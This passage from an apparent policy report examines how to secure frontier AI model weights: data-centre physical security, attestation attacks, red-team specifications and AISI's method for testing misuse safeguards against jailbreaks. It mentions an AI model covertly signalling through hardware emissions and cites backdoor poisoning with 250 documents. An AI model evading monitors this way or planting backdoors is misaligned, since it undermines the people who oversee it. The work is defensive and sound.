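Visitors and maintenance workers get past the doors legitimately. The Task Force divides jobs into five sensitivity levels and lets only people at the highest level enter a Red Zone unescorted, with two of them present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, needs a continuous escort from that group, and all their activities must be logged. To test this, someone posing as a technician can leave a harmless tagged object near a rack. The testers then record whether the escort notices and whether the visit can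 be reconstructed from the log. Escorts who understand the equipment will probably do better than those who only keep the visitor in sight, so the testers should report results for the two groups separately.

Vetting is meant to keep out people who would misuse their access. Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and the company checks their answers against sources that private firms may lawfully use. It also interviews candidates and their referees for the two highest levels. It rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Testers can submit fictitious applications with a false degree or an undisclosed foreign employer and count how many the screeners catch. They can also plant a warning sign in the monitoring system and time how long the company takes to suspend the employee's access.

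These tests don't cover applicants with honest records whom a state recruits later, which is a serious danger at this level. The Task Force acknowledges that private vetting is inherently limited and relies partly on the two-person rules to compensate.

Another weakness of the draft is that companies certify their own Red Zones, through either the company's security officer or the site's security manager. The Task Force lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside tester's findings would be better evidence than the company's own certificate.

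### Signals that leak from equipment

Computers give off radio waves and cause small disturbances in their power supply. An eavesdropper may be able to extract sensitive information from either. The countermeasures are known by the US government term TEMPEST. In a Red Zone, they include radio shielding, dedicated power conditioning and a ban on wireless devices. Inside the enclaves, the racks that process protected models need their own shielding, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

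To test the shielding, engineers place a transmitter of known strength on one side and a receiver on the other. They repeat the measurement across the frequency range and around every door, seam and cable opening. The result depends on the weakest point, so an average would be misleading. If a worn door seal reduces the protection at one spot from 100 decibels to 80, 100 times as much power gets through there.

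This measures the shielding accurately, but it doesn't show whether an eavesdropper could use what still escapes. That depends on how close the eavesdropper can get, what equipment they have and what the servers are doing. The Task Force also thinks that an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions to communicate. Testers could imitate this by running a program that changes the load on a processor in a known pattern and trying to detect the pattern outside. The Task Force also leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

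### Tampering and the supply chain

An attacker who can alter equipment before delivery does not need to enter the site. The Task Force warns that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses every other safeguard. Buyers have limited power to demand better protection because only a few companies make specialised AI hardware. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, describes the supply chain for this hardware as concentrated and poorly secured.

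In part of the test, an auditor uses records to trace randomly chosen components back through their suppliers, and checks whether the security terms in the main contract also bind the subcontractors. This can reveal dependencies that a list of direct suppliers would omit. The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between facilities, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. If both devices contain the same chip or software library, one flaw could still defeat both. The think tank IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Department of Commerce map these supply chains, which would give auditors something to compare a company's records with.

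Inspectors also examine the hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The Task Force requires functional tests on a sample of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, before the company accepts delivery. These tests check that the host computer cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, that the accelerator can prove its identity, and that it rejects firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has not signed.

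Inspecting a random sample of chips, like auditing randomly chosen servers, can easily miss a flaw that affects only a few. Suppose that 10 accelerators in a delivery of 100,000 have been altered. A random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including any of them, and inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 for a 95% chance. They might also examine an altered chip and miss the change. Testers can measure how often that happens by mixing boards with known, harmless alterations into a delivery.

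Once an accelerator is installed, its tamper protection should detect attempts to open or modify it and may respond by erasing sensitive data. Testers can check this protection on spare units, since a successful test may destroy the device.

### Which tests have to come first

Some of these tests are possible or useful only before construction ends or equipment enters service. The Task Force has not published a test schedule, so the division below is based on the draft's requirements.

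| Safeguard | Before construction ends or first use | Repeated on the running site |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling of the Red Zone | Inspect the enclosure and every opening for pipes and cables while they are still visible; measure soundproofing | Inspect new openings and repairs |
| Entry and alarms | Check that doors and sensors leave no unwatched route | Attempts to follow staff in; alarm drills |
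| Visitors and maintenance | Check that repair areas and routes allow continuous escort | Planted visitors; comparison of logs with actual visits |
| Shielding | Measure the whole enclosure and each rack before installing servers | Measure doors, seals and altered sections again |
| Accelerators | Review security features before the chip design is final; inspect deliveries | Repeat functional tests; remove a sample for inspection |
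| Supply chain | Trace critical parts and check contracts | Trace replacement parts and new suppliers |
| Staff | Screen people before granting access | Screen again; test the suspension of access |

Timing also affects whether a failed test leads to a repair. If engineers find a gap in the shielding while the hall is empty, the builder can repair it. Once the hall is full of servers, the repair may mean shutting down a service that customers depend on, so the operator has a strong reason to accept the gap as an exception. A contract that withholds the final payment until the building passes would help, but only for tests done before handover.

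### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Running a model requires decrypting its weights. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by processing them in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. Even the machine's operating system and administrators should be able to read only encrypted memory.

The owner of the weights also needs to confirm that the distant machine has this protection, and can do so through remote attestation. When the machine starts, its hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key stored in the chip. The owner's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. According to NVIDIA, the machine receives the key that decrypts the model only after passing this check.

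Anthropic has described confidential inference, which applies these methods to a model in service, as one component of its effort to protect its weights. In a joint paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that it protects a model only during inference, so an attacker could still steal the weights from an insecure backup. To test attestation, an evaluator can start a machine with altered software and see whether the owner's server refuses to release the key. The test has to cover the complete process, because a chip may report its software correctly to a server that nobody has configured to reject anything.

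Physical attacks create a harder problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest trusted execution environments of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker inserts a small, cheap device between a memory module and its slot, and must also control the core of the operating system. The attack takes about three minutes, after which nobody can trust the machine's protections. The researchers told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's graphics processors were affected because their attestation depends on the protected environment on the main processor.

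Intel (2025) replied that such physical attacks remained out of scope, and AMD took the same view. A chip maker can reasonably sell a product that protects against a dishonest administrator but not against someone who takes the server apart. But a developer that cites the product as protection against its cloud provider's staff is relying on a guarantee that the manufacturer does not give. A software test would not reveal the problem, because a compromised machine may produce an attestation that looks valid.

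The draft deals with this gap by restricting who can reach the servers and by requiring tamper protection wherever sensitive data exists unencrypted, including in the accelerator's computing cores. The accelerator must also control access to its own memory, so that a compromised host cannot override this control. The Task Force does not know whether chips with all these features will be available in time. Until they are, protecting the weights in use depends heavily on doors, escorts and guards. An intruder who defeats this physical security can then defeat the attestation as well, so the two layers are not independent.

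Guards who respond to an alarm within 5 minutes meet the limit, but the TEE.fail attack takes only 3 minutes, so an intruder who had already compromised the operating system might finish before they arrived. Guards would therefore have to take any machine within the intruder's reach out of service until someone had inspected it, and alarm drills should test whether they do.

### RAND's secure inference data centre and NIST's draft

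RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility designed to meet SL5 by doing much less than an ordinary data centre. It would run trained models but not train new ones. Its designers divide it into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. They use formal methods to prove mathematically that critical components, including the rules by which the parts exchange data, have specified properties. RAND says operators could build such facilities today with proven technologies, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their software is fixed and their connectivity is limited.

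Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices for a data centre that must withstand state attackers. Their March presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, in which Comer represented RAND, described a site with no networking, few people present and tight limits on what may be carried in. Its users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young argued that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre brings limited benefits.

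NIST's draft, SP 800-239, covers much less of the problem. Guo and Tomlinson released it for comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. They compare AI data centres with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance, and divide the computing environment into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. The draft excludes the site perimeter, the building, its power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, although it lists some threats from suppliers and insiders. A separate NIST project will deal with the excluded areas.

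| | SL5 draft | RAND's design | NIST SP 800-239 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the data centre | Training and running models | Running trained models only | Training and running models, often for several customers |
| Intended attacker | OC5 | The most advanced states | A wide range, including criminals, insiders and states |
| Software | Approved code in the enclaves, experiments elsewhere | Fixed | Frequently changing |
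| Physical security | Detailed construction and entry requirements | Restricted access built into the design | Outside the scope |
| Basis for a test | 43 controls, some with values still open | Specified behaviour of a small number of components | Threats and general recommendations |

RAND's design would be the easiest to test thoroughly. Fixed software doesn't need a new evaluation every week, and testers can check a data diode by trying to send data backwards through it. But the mathematical proofs apply to the design, so inspectors would still have to check that the builders followed it and that nobody has added anything since. The facility also has to send answers to its users, so testers would need to try to get weights out the same way.

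The NIST draft is better suited to finding gaps than to certifying a site. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing to keep data from the data centre's operators, who are the most likely to have the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. An operator who followed this advice without the missing guidance on buildings and staff would have the problem that TEE.fail exposed. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend "verification-by-design", which means planning tests and monitoring from the earliest stages of development. This agrees with the Task Force's reasons for starting early.

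A standard for SL3 would be relevant to more companies. The programme for a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND titled "RAND SL3 Standard", but no such standard appears to have been published by early October. At the same workshop, a member of the SL5 Task Force presented AI705, an overlay that adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres.

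### Cost, productivity and government help

In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the Task Force's leaders, raised many of the practical objections herself. She thinks that strictly separating information between teams, as secret government programmes do, would make AI research prohibitively unproductive. Many technical staff at US developers are foreign citizens whom the companies cannot replace, and government clearances take too long. Few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Developers also lack the time to move the whole supply chain to the United States.

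The draft addresses some of this by applying the strictest rules only to the enclaves. Elsewhere on the protected network, researchers can run experimental code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as it stays in a confined environment. Red Zones can be in several places, so engineers could work in one near their homes, though they would have to leave their phones outside. The draft addresses training less well. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres in different places to train one model, but the draft prohibits direct network links between enclaves, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The Task Force acknowledges that this problem is unsolved, and a developer that depends on such training could not adopt the draft as it is.

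The Task Force's main argument on cost is that a company that prepares early keeps the option of moving to SL5 later, whereas one that waits may have no quick way to get there at any price. This justifies spending money on construction and chip design before the threat is certain, but a competitor that skips the expense can still build sooner. Thiergart therefore suggested rewarding secure developers with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. The think tank IFP has proposed connecting large data centres to the electricity grid faster if they reduce their demand when necessary and take strong security measures. Its proposal mainly aims to protect the grid, so regulators would have to add requirements for securing model weights before it helped prevent their theft.

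*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need advice and support from intelligence and security agencies to reach the upper levels. According to the Task Force, agencies could share information for vetting, and they have access to stronger encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip manufacturers that is closed to private companies without government contracts. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's original study, calls for a national effort to reach that level. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) identifies an administrative obstacle in the United States, where the AI industry does not have the formal status of critical infrastructure and so lacks the arrangements for sharing information and coordinating protection that come with it.

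RAND claims that its inference facility can be built with existing technology, but a developer that trains new models could not work with the facility's fixed software and almost no connectivity. The claim therefore does not settle how much government help is necessary. Some of RAND's experts feared that even SL5 might not stop an OC5 operation, but Thiergart argued that strong security would at least make attacks much more expensive and gain time. She also wanted the intelligence agencies to help with red-teaming, since they know attack methods that commercial testers may never have seen.

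## Specifications for red teams that imitate state attackers

Thiergart's wish for help from the intelligence agencies reflects a gap in the red-team services developers can buy. *AI Security Priorities*, a July agenda for the field by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that commercial red teams can imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but none can fully imitate OC5. It adds that the field has no shared specification for such exercises, so no standard sets how large the team must be, how long it works or what it may do. A developer could hire three people for a fortnight, forbid them to deceive its staff, and truthfully announce that a red team had failed to reach the weights.

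### The authors' interests and the review

Three of the agenda's twelve authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the company and own part of it. The authors disclose that a red-teaming specification could enlarge the market for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the agenda. RAND, which employs several of the other authors, had the agenda reviewed by people with no financial interest in the organisations it affects. The reviewers received the full disclosure. RAND asked them whether the method favoured the authors with a conflict of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

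The agenda draws on more than 20 experts. Fourteen scored possible projects for importance at a workshop, and seven others judged how hard each would be. The red-teaming specification came second for cost-effectiveness, which combines importance with the effort required and how much others are already doing, but it did not make the top ten for importance alone. These scores show that a small group of specialists thought a specification would be useful and fairly easy to produce. Individual authors proposed its contents, drawing on their own experience as well as the workshop.

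The statement about OC5 also rests on its authors' knowledge, since nobody has tested commercial red teams against a known state operation. It is still credible, because a company that sells red-teaming has little reason to understate what red teams can do. But the agenda does not independently confirm RAND's 2024 study of model weights, because Lahav co-wrote that study and Sella Nevo, who led it, is a senior author of the agenda.

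### What a specification would settle

Gekker and colleagues set out what a specification should cover but leave most of the values open. They give no team size, budget or duration for any attacker class. RAND's 2024 benchmarks already contain some red-teaming requirements, also mostly without numbers.

At SL2, RAND asks only for a review and penetration test by an accredited outside firm. From SL3, it asks for an elite external team whose members have a record of finding and exploiting flaws. From SL4, the team must also have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Gekker and colleagues also call for expertise in AI systems, because a conventional team might overlook checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) or an internal AI assistant that could speed up an intruder's work.

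RAND asks for red teams to have "significant funding", which is hard to check. Gekker and colleagues want the specification to state how many working years of elite expertise the team needs and how much money it needs for operations. Matching the attacker's resources would be expensive. OC3 can plausibly be read as ten people working for six months, or five working years. OC4 amounts to 100 working years, and OC5 to several thousand. Red teams at the upper levels will always be much smaller than the attackers they imitate, so they need some other advantage.

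The red team gets a head start in the form of access. For OC5, Gekker and colleagues propose giving it insider credentials, physical access to the facility, full knowledge of the system, and network access that stands in for a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the vendor). RAND asks for much of this at SL3, where the team receives the system's design and code, an employee's credentials, and any further access it requests to test another part of the system. At SL4, testers also start on the server that holds the weights and look for a way to get data out.

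The specification should state whether the team may run malicious code, deceive employees, enter buildings and recruit insiders. The team can simulate recruitment with an employee who agrees in advance to act as if a foreign service had bribed her. A developer may have good reasons to forbid a tactic, but it should then publish the ban next to the result, since a team that may not deceive anyone, for example, has not tested one of the easiest ways into a company.

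Gekker and colleagues say that a specification should define when the team may work without the security staff's knowledge. Secrecy matters if the exercise is meant to measure detection, because defenders who expect an attack watch more closely than usual. Someone at the developer still has to know about the exercise, to prevent guards from calling the police and a real intrusion from being mistaken for the test.

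Gekker and colleagues suggest, as examples, allowing two weeks to fix an urgent weakness and four weeks to fix a high-priority one, after which the red team would test the repair. A short deadline is suitable for a software flaw but not for a structural problem such as a badly placed wall. It also tempts the developer to close only the route that the team used. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that for persistent attackers the exposed surface is itself the vulnerability and "Finding a bug there is just a detail." When retesting, the team should therefore look for other routes to the same target. The specification should also cover weaknesses that the team noticed but had no time to exploit, and define when repeated findings require a new design.

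A developer chooses and pays its red team, and may prefer to rehire a team that finds little. To address this, Gekker and colleagues suggest approving teams in advance, rewarding thorough discovery, and varying the strategies used in successive exercises. These measures would help, although a bonus per finding may encourage testers to collect many small flaws when they should be pursuing one difficult route to the weights.

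From SL3 upwards, RAND asks for independent security layers, each of which should remain secure even if all the others have failed. Its most demanding requirement is that testers attack every layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security, even if the others hold.

### What banks have learned from threat-led testing

Financial regulators have already written specifications of this kind. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014 to test important British financial firms against realistic attacks. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework for authorities across the European Union. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms selected by their regulators to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years.

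CBEST has four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. TIBER-EU combines the middle two into one testing phase, but the work is similar. First, a small control team inside the bank agrees with the regulator which critical services to test. Intelligence specialists then study who would plausibly attack the bank and how, and use their findings to write scenarios. The red team carries out these scenarios against live systems without telling the bank's ordinary defenders. At closure, the red team and the defenders review the exercise together, and the bank writes a repair plan.

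The EU's detailed rules from 2025 set numerical requirements of a kind that AI developers lack. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Three people working for 12 weeks provide 36 weeks of work, or about 0.7 working years. That is far below OC4, so the rules are a better guide to organising a test than to the effort needed to imitate a state.

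When a red team gets stuck, the banks' procedure also lets the control team give it a "leg-up", such as a password or a foothold on an internal computer. The red team can then test the remaining defences instead of spending most of the exercise on the outer ones. The report records the help, so readers can see which steps the attackers achieved alone.

Gekker and colleagues want AI-specific methods for purple-teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together, because defenders can learn from an attack as soon as they see it. The EU rules for banks put purple-teaming after the secret, active attack phase, so that cooperation does not spoil the measurement of how well defenders detect the attack.

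The Bank of England's summaries of CBEST results repeatedly describe basic weaknesses, including poor passwords, badly configured systems and excessive access rights. Routine testing can find these more cheaply than an imitation of a state attacker, so an AI developer should use it to find and fix them before paying for an OC4 exercise. RAND similarly advises having mature controls at one security level before investing in the next.

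Some features of the bank tests transfer less easily to AI developers. Three years is a long interval between tests for a developer that replaces its leading model and rebuilds the surrounding systems several times in that period. Bank testers can draw on a large public record of attacks, but the record of state operations against AI developers is small, so commercial intelligence specialists would have to guess at the methods that make OC5 different. TIBER-EU also has no pass mark, because it is meant to help a bank improve, whereas a developer that claims to meet a security level needs criteria that could show the claim to be false.

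### Why a test should start inside

Suppose an outsider has to complete four stages to steal a model's weights. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the attacker has completed the earlier stages.

| Stage | Chance of success | Chance that an outsider gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| Gain control of an employee's computer | 0.5 | 50% |
| Take over an account on the research network | 0.3 | 15% |
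| Reach a server that holds the weights | 0.2 | 3% |
| Copy the weights out unnoticed | 0.1 | 0.3% |

The outsider's overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 0.3%. An insider whose job gives her access to the server starts at the fourth stage and has a 10% chance, about 33 times as high.

A red team that always starts outside would reach the fourth stage in only 3% of exercises, and the other 97% would provide no evidence about the controls on copying. The developer would need 231 full exercises for an even chance of seeing a complete theft. If the team starts at the server, it needs only seven attempts for the same chance.

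The starting point also affects what the developer repairs. If better protection of staff computers cuts the first probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the outsider's chance falls to 0.03%, but the insider's remains at 10%. Cutting the last probability from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces both chances by a factor of ten. A developer that tests only from outside sees the same tenfold improvement from either measure and would probably choose the cheaper one.

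### Does the head start exaggerate the danger?

The 10% figure is the chance of theft once an attacker has insider access. Real attackers aren't given that access, so a developer might object that the figure is too alarming to publish. If an attacker obtains an insider with probability q and otherwise attacks from outside, the overall chance of theft is 0.1q + 0.003(1 − q). This is 0.4% when q is 1%, 1.3% when q is 10%, and about 8% when q is 80%. Once q exceeds about 3%, the insider route adds more to the overall chance than the outside route.

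RAND's feasibility scores give some idea of q. A score of 4 means a 60–80% chance that one operation succeeds, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Bribing somebody useful, or winning their cooperation in another way, scores 4 for the most capable OC3 actors and for OC4, and 5 for OC5. Placing a job candidate scores only 1 for OC3, meaning at most 20%, but 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. These estimates assume a target with only SL1 protection, and an insider can be useful to a thief without having access to the weight server. q should therefore be lower for a developer that vets people carefully and authorises few of them. Even so, the scores suggest that it is realistic to give an insider to a red team that is imitating a state.

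However, a red team can be given more information than many real insiders would have. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when anyone opens it, and most employees should not know where they are. A team with the complete system design would avoid traps that would catch many of those insiders. No exercise can measure deterrence either, because testers don't risk prison. An employee who knows that the company monitors every use of the weights and will prosecute may never attempt a theft.

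In other respects the exercise is weaker than a real attack. Testers can't threaten an employee's family, and they have months where a state may have years. An attacker who has fought through three stages has also learned a great deal about the target, and so may be more likely to succeed at the fourth than a team that starts there. Nobody can calculate the net effect of these errors, and a single combined score would hide them. The report should give the result for each stage separately and list all the help the team received, as the bank tests do for leg-ups.

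The developer and the red team also need to agree beforehand on which starting points are in scope. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded sophisticated insiders, so the company could have called a theft that started on the server holding the model's weights out of scope. But an outside criminal can get into the same position by hijacking an account.

### An illustrative plan for one developer

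The plan below is an illustration, and its developer, team sizes, durations and most of its pass criteria are invented. The developer's model is 2 terabytes (TB), and the testers try to steal a dummy file of the same size. The physical tasks use the methods described for the draft SL5 standard.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 8 commercial testers | 20 testers, some with experience against intelligence services | 40 testers, including government specialists |
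| Duration of attack | 16 weeks | 39 weeks | 78 weeks |
| Starting access | Design and code; first no foothold, then a researcher's laptop and login | As at SL3, then an administrator's login, then a foothold on the weight server | As at SL4, plus a cooperating member of the trusted staff and a compromised device inside the isolated network |
| Cyber tasks | Copy out the dummy weights; alter training data unnoticed | The same, with separate attacks on each of four layers | The same for eight layers; get data past the staff who review everything that leaves |
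| Physical tasks | Enter the data centre as a false visitor; leave a harmless device | Reach the weight server; connect a device to it | Repeat with the insider's help; get an altered component through inspection |
| Pass criteria | Less than 1% of the file leaves; both layers hold separately; defenders detect the misuse of the login | All four layers hold; output stays below the agreed cap; defenders find the foothold and remove it | All eight layers hold; reviewers stop every planted transfer; defenders trace every alteration |
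| After the attack | Repair and retest before claiming the level | The same, with a different team for the retest | The same, with a government team for the retest |

At an assumed $10,000 per tester per week, the attacks would cost about $1.3 million at SL3, $7.8 million at SL4 and $31 million at SL5. The first two figures are close to the OC3 and OC4 budget ceilings of $1 million and $10 million, but the third is only about 3% of the $1 billion available to an OC5 operation. The gap in staffing is already large at SL4, where the team contributes 15 working years and an OC4 attacker has 100. Because of these gaps, testers start with more access at each level.

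The 1% limit at SL3 is based on RAND's remark that such a small part of the weights may not be useful to a thief, though RAND says this could change. For SL4, RAND suggests a hardware cap on total output of perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the invented model, that would be 100 gigabytes (GB) per year, or 75 GB during the exercise. The developer could fail a 1% limit even if its cap worked as designed, so the plan uses the cap as the criterion for SL4.

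Even with the cap, an attacker with enough time could steal a useful part of the weights. To allow for compression and partial theft, RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the weights' full size. At 5% a year, a tenth leaves in two years, which is too slow for a one-year OC4 operation but not for an OC5 operation lasting several years. RAND's SL5 benchmark also allows up to 50 GB a month to leave a completely isolated network, by any means, if several people approve each extraction. At that rate, a tenth of the invented model could leave in four months. The reviewers are therefore a more important barrier than the cap, and the SL5 team should spend much of its time trying to get disguised data past them.

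The task of altering training data goes beyond RAND's levels, which cover only theft. Gekker and colleagues want red teams to also look for ways to sabotage a developer's work. Limits on outgoing data give no protection against altered training data, because the intruder doesn't need to take any data out. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Testers should use harmless marked files and remove them before training starts.

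A pass under this plan would be weak statistical evidence of security. If a team makes one complete attempt and fails, the result is compatible at the usual 95% standard with an attacker who succeeds up to 95% of the time. Attacking each layer repeatedly gives more information, and for most developers the resulting list of weaknesses will be more useful than the pass. A failed test is much easier to interpret, because one successful theft by a team with OC3 resources and realistic access casts serious doubt on a claim of SL3.

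### What government red teams could add

Intelligence agencies know how states attack, so they can choose a realistic starting point for an OC5 exercise, whereas a commercial team would have to guess. They also have staff with experience of such operations and may have their own zero-days. For the United States, Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly exercises against strategically important AI systems. The teams would use zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and insider credentials, and developers would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly.

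A quarterly schedule is poorly suited to imitating an attacker who works for years. Even the 12-week minimum for EU banks would fill almost the whole quarter, leaving no time for repairs or a retest. Quarterly exercises could work as short assumed-breach tests of one stage or layer at a time. A longer, less frequent operation would then have to test whether an intruder can stay hidden and combine several weaknesses.

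Banerjee and Aarne would have intelligence agencies attack the infrastructure and private companies specialising in machine-learning security try to poison the models. This division makes sense because someone who can break into a protected network isn't necessarily good at hiding a backdoor in training data. The two groups would still need to run some exercises together, because a state could use a break-in to deliver the poisoned data.

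Agencies have a reason to hold back their best methods. RAND notes that using a zero-day risks exposing it, which may make it useless for other operations. An agency that attacks a developer with one also has to decide whether to report the flaw so that the developer can repair it. The simulated zero-day proposed by Gekker and colleagues avoids much of this problem. The agency tells the control team what access such a flaw would provide, the team grants it, and the exercise continues. This shows what the defenders could do about an intruder who already had the access, but not whether they would have noticed the flaw being used.

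The government's role would also affect how openly a developer cooperates. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on expert interviews and a study of seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power and health care. One of its models for AI is a compulsory regime in which government penetration tests help verify compliance and penalties can include suspending a developer's operations. Another is voluntary and gives developers more access to government testers without imposing a standard. Mitch and colleagues expect the compulsory regime to achieve the most security at the highest cost to industry, and the voluntary one to help only in some areas and at firms that take part.

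A developer that could lose its permission to operate by failing the test has a reason to dispute every login the red team requests. It has less reason to obstruct a team it invited, but it can then ignore the report. The EU takes an intermediate approach with banks. A selected bank must take the test and plan its repairs, but there is no pass mark, so it has less to lose by giving the red team a good starting position.

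## The UK AI Security Institute's method for evaluating misuse safeguards

Some developers invite the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, to attack their deployed models under voluntary agreements. Its testers pose as malicious users and look mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a five-step method for working out what such tests prove. The method covers misuse of the running model but not theft of its weights.

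### Five steps, followed for one classifier

Suppose a developer wants to stop its chatbot from helping people make biological weapons, so it builds a classifier that reads every answer and withholds the harmful ones. This example and its figures are invented.

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must prevent. A usage policy forbids misuse of the model, but people who intend harm will ignore it, so AISI recommends turning the rule into a requirement on the safeguards. The requirement should specify the types of attacker and any assumptions. This developer writes that the classifier must keep a lone person without biological training from getting substantial help, even after six months of trying. The developer assumes that nobody has stolen the model's weights.

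The developer then writes a plan listing its safeguards. In AISI's terms, system safeguards restrict what a user can get from the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. The classifier is a system safeguard. The developer adds an identity check for new accounts as an access safeguard and, as a maintenance safeguard, retrains the classifier every night on newly reported jailbreaks.

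The developer then gathers evidence. The classifier withholds 990 of 1,000 harmful answers in a stored test set. Ten outside red-teamers spend up to 40 hours each attacking the classifier, and one finds a universal jailbreak after 30 hours. The stored answers test whether the classifier recognises familiar material, while the red-teamers can change their approach whenever it blocks them. AISI also suggests automated attacks, and it wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's.

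Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer also needs a plan to reassess its safeguards after release. It retrains the classifier against the red-teamer's jailbreak, confirms that the jailbreak no longer works, and schedules new tests every three months and whenever somebody publishes a new jailbreaking method.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient. AISI encourages developers to show their written justification to outside reviewers and to publish a version, redacted if necessary. In this example, a reviewer notices that all 1,000 stored answers are in English. The developer translates them, finds that the classifier now misses 80, and postpones the release, though AISI's advice does not require it to.

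The five steps make gaps easier to find, but they don't determine whether 30 hours of expert work is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a safety case as one way to answer that question.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a chosen threshold. Several of these researchers work at AISI. The attackers in their example are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has to argue separately that its assistant adds no serious risk by helping anyone else.

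Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a novice would plausibly make. Each red-teamer then tries to get useful answers to as many of them as possible, in any order. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards. This gives a curve for each red-teamer, relating hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

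The test has to adjust for two safeguards, account bans and patching. If the developer banned its red-teamers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so they keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty for every ban they would have received. A separate team sets the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Nightly patching would come too late in the test, because a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, whereas a real attacker can use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore updates its safeguards after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

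The developer then estimates how much this delay reduces the danger. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), how long people persist, and how the chance of success p grows with time. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards slow attackers down without otherwise changing what they do. If w is the time spent on useful work and E the time spent on evading safeguards, then

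p_post(w + E) = p_pre(w),

where "pre" means the assistant without safeguards and "post" the assistant with them. The expected damage per year is a × D × the average of p over the times at which people give up. Subtracting the damage expected with no assistant at all gives the increase in risk that the assistant causes.

Safeguards can therefore prevent an attack even if they can be broken. A novice who will give up after 12 weeks, and who spends 9 of them jailbreaking the model, gets only as far as he would have in 3 weeks with an unprotected model.

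### An example with small numbers

Suppose 100 novices attempt an attack each year. Sixty give up after 4 weeks, thirty after 12 and ten after 40, so together they work for 1,000 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.01 percentage points to a novice's chance of success without an AI assistant, and 0.1 points with an unprotected one. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then 0.1 without the assistant and 1 with it.

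Each novice works 40 hours a week and makes 10 requests in a week of useful work. If evading the safeguards takes 12 hours per request, each week of useful work requires three more weeks of jailbreaking. The novices then progress at a quarter of the speed they would without safeguards, and the expected number of attacks falls to 0.25. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

| Case | Expected attacks per year | Increase caused by the assistant |
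|---|---|---|
| 12 hours of evasion per request | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 6 hours per request | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 12 hours per request, but twice as many attempts | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One universal jailbreak, which takes each novice 40 hours to find and keeps working | 0.90 | 0.80 |
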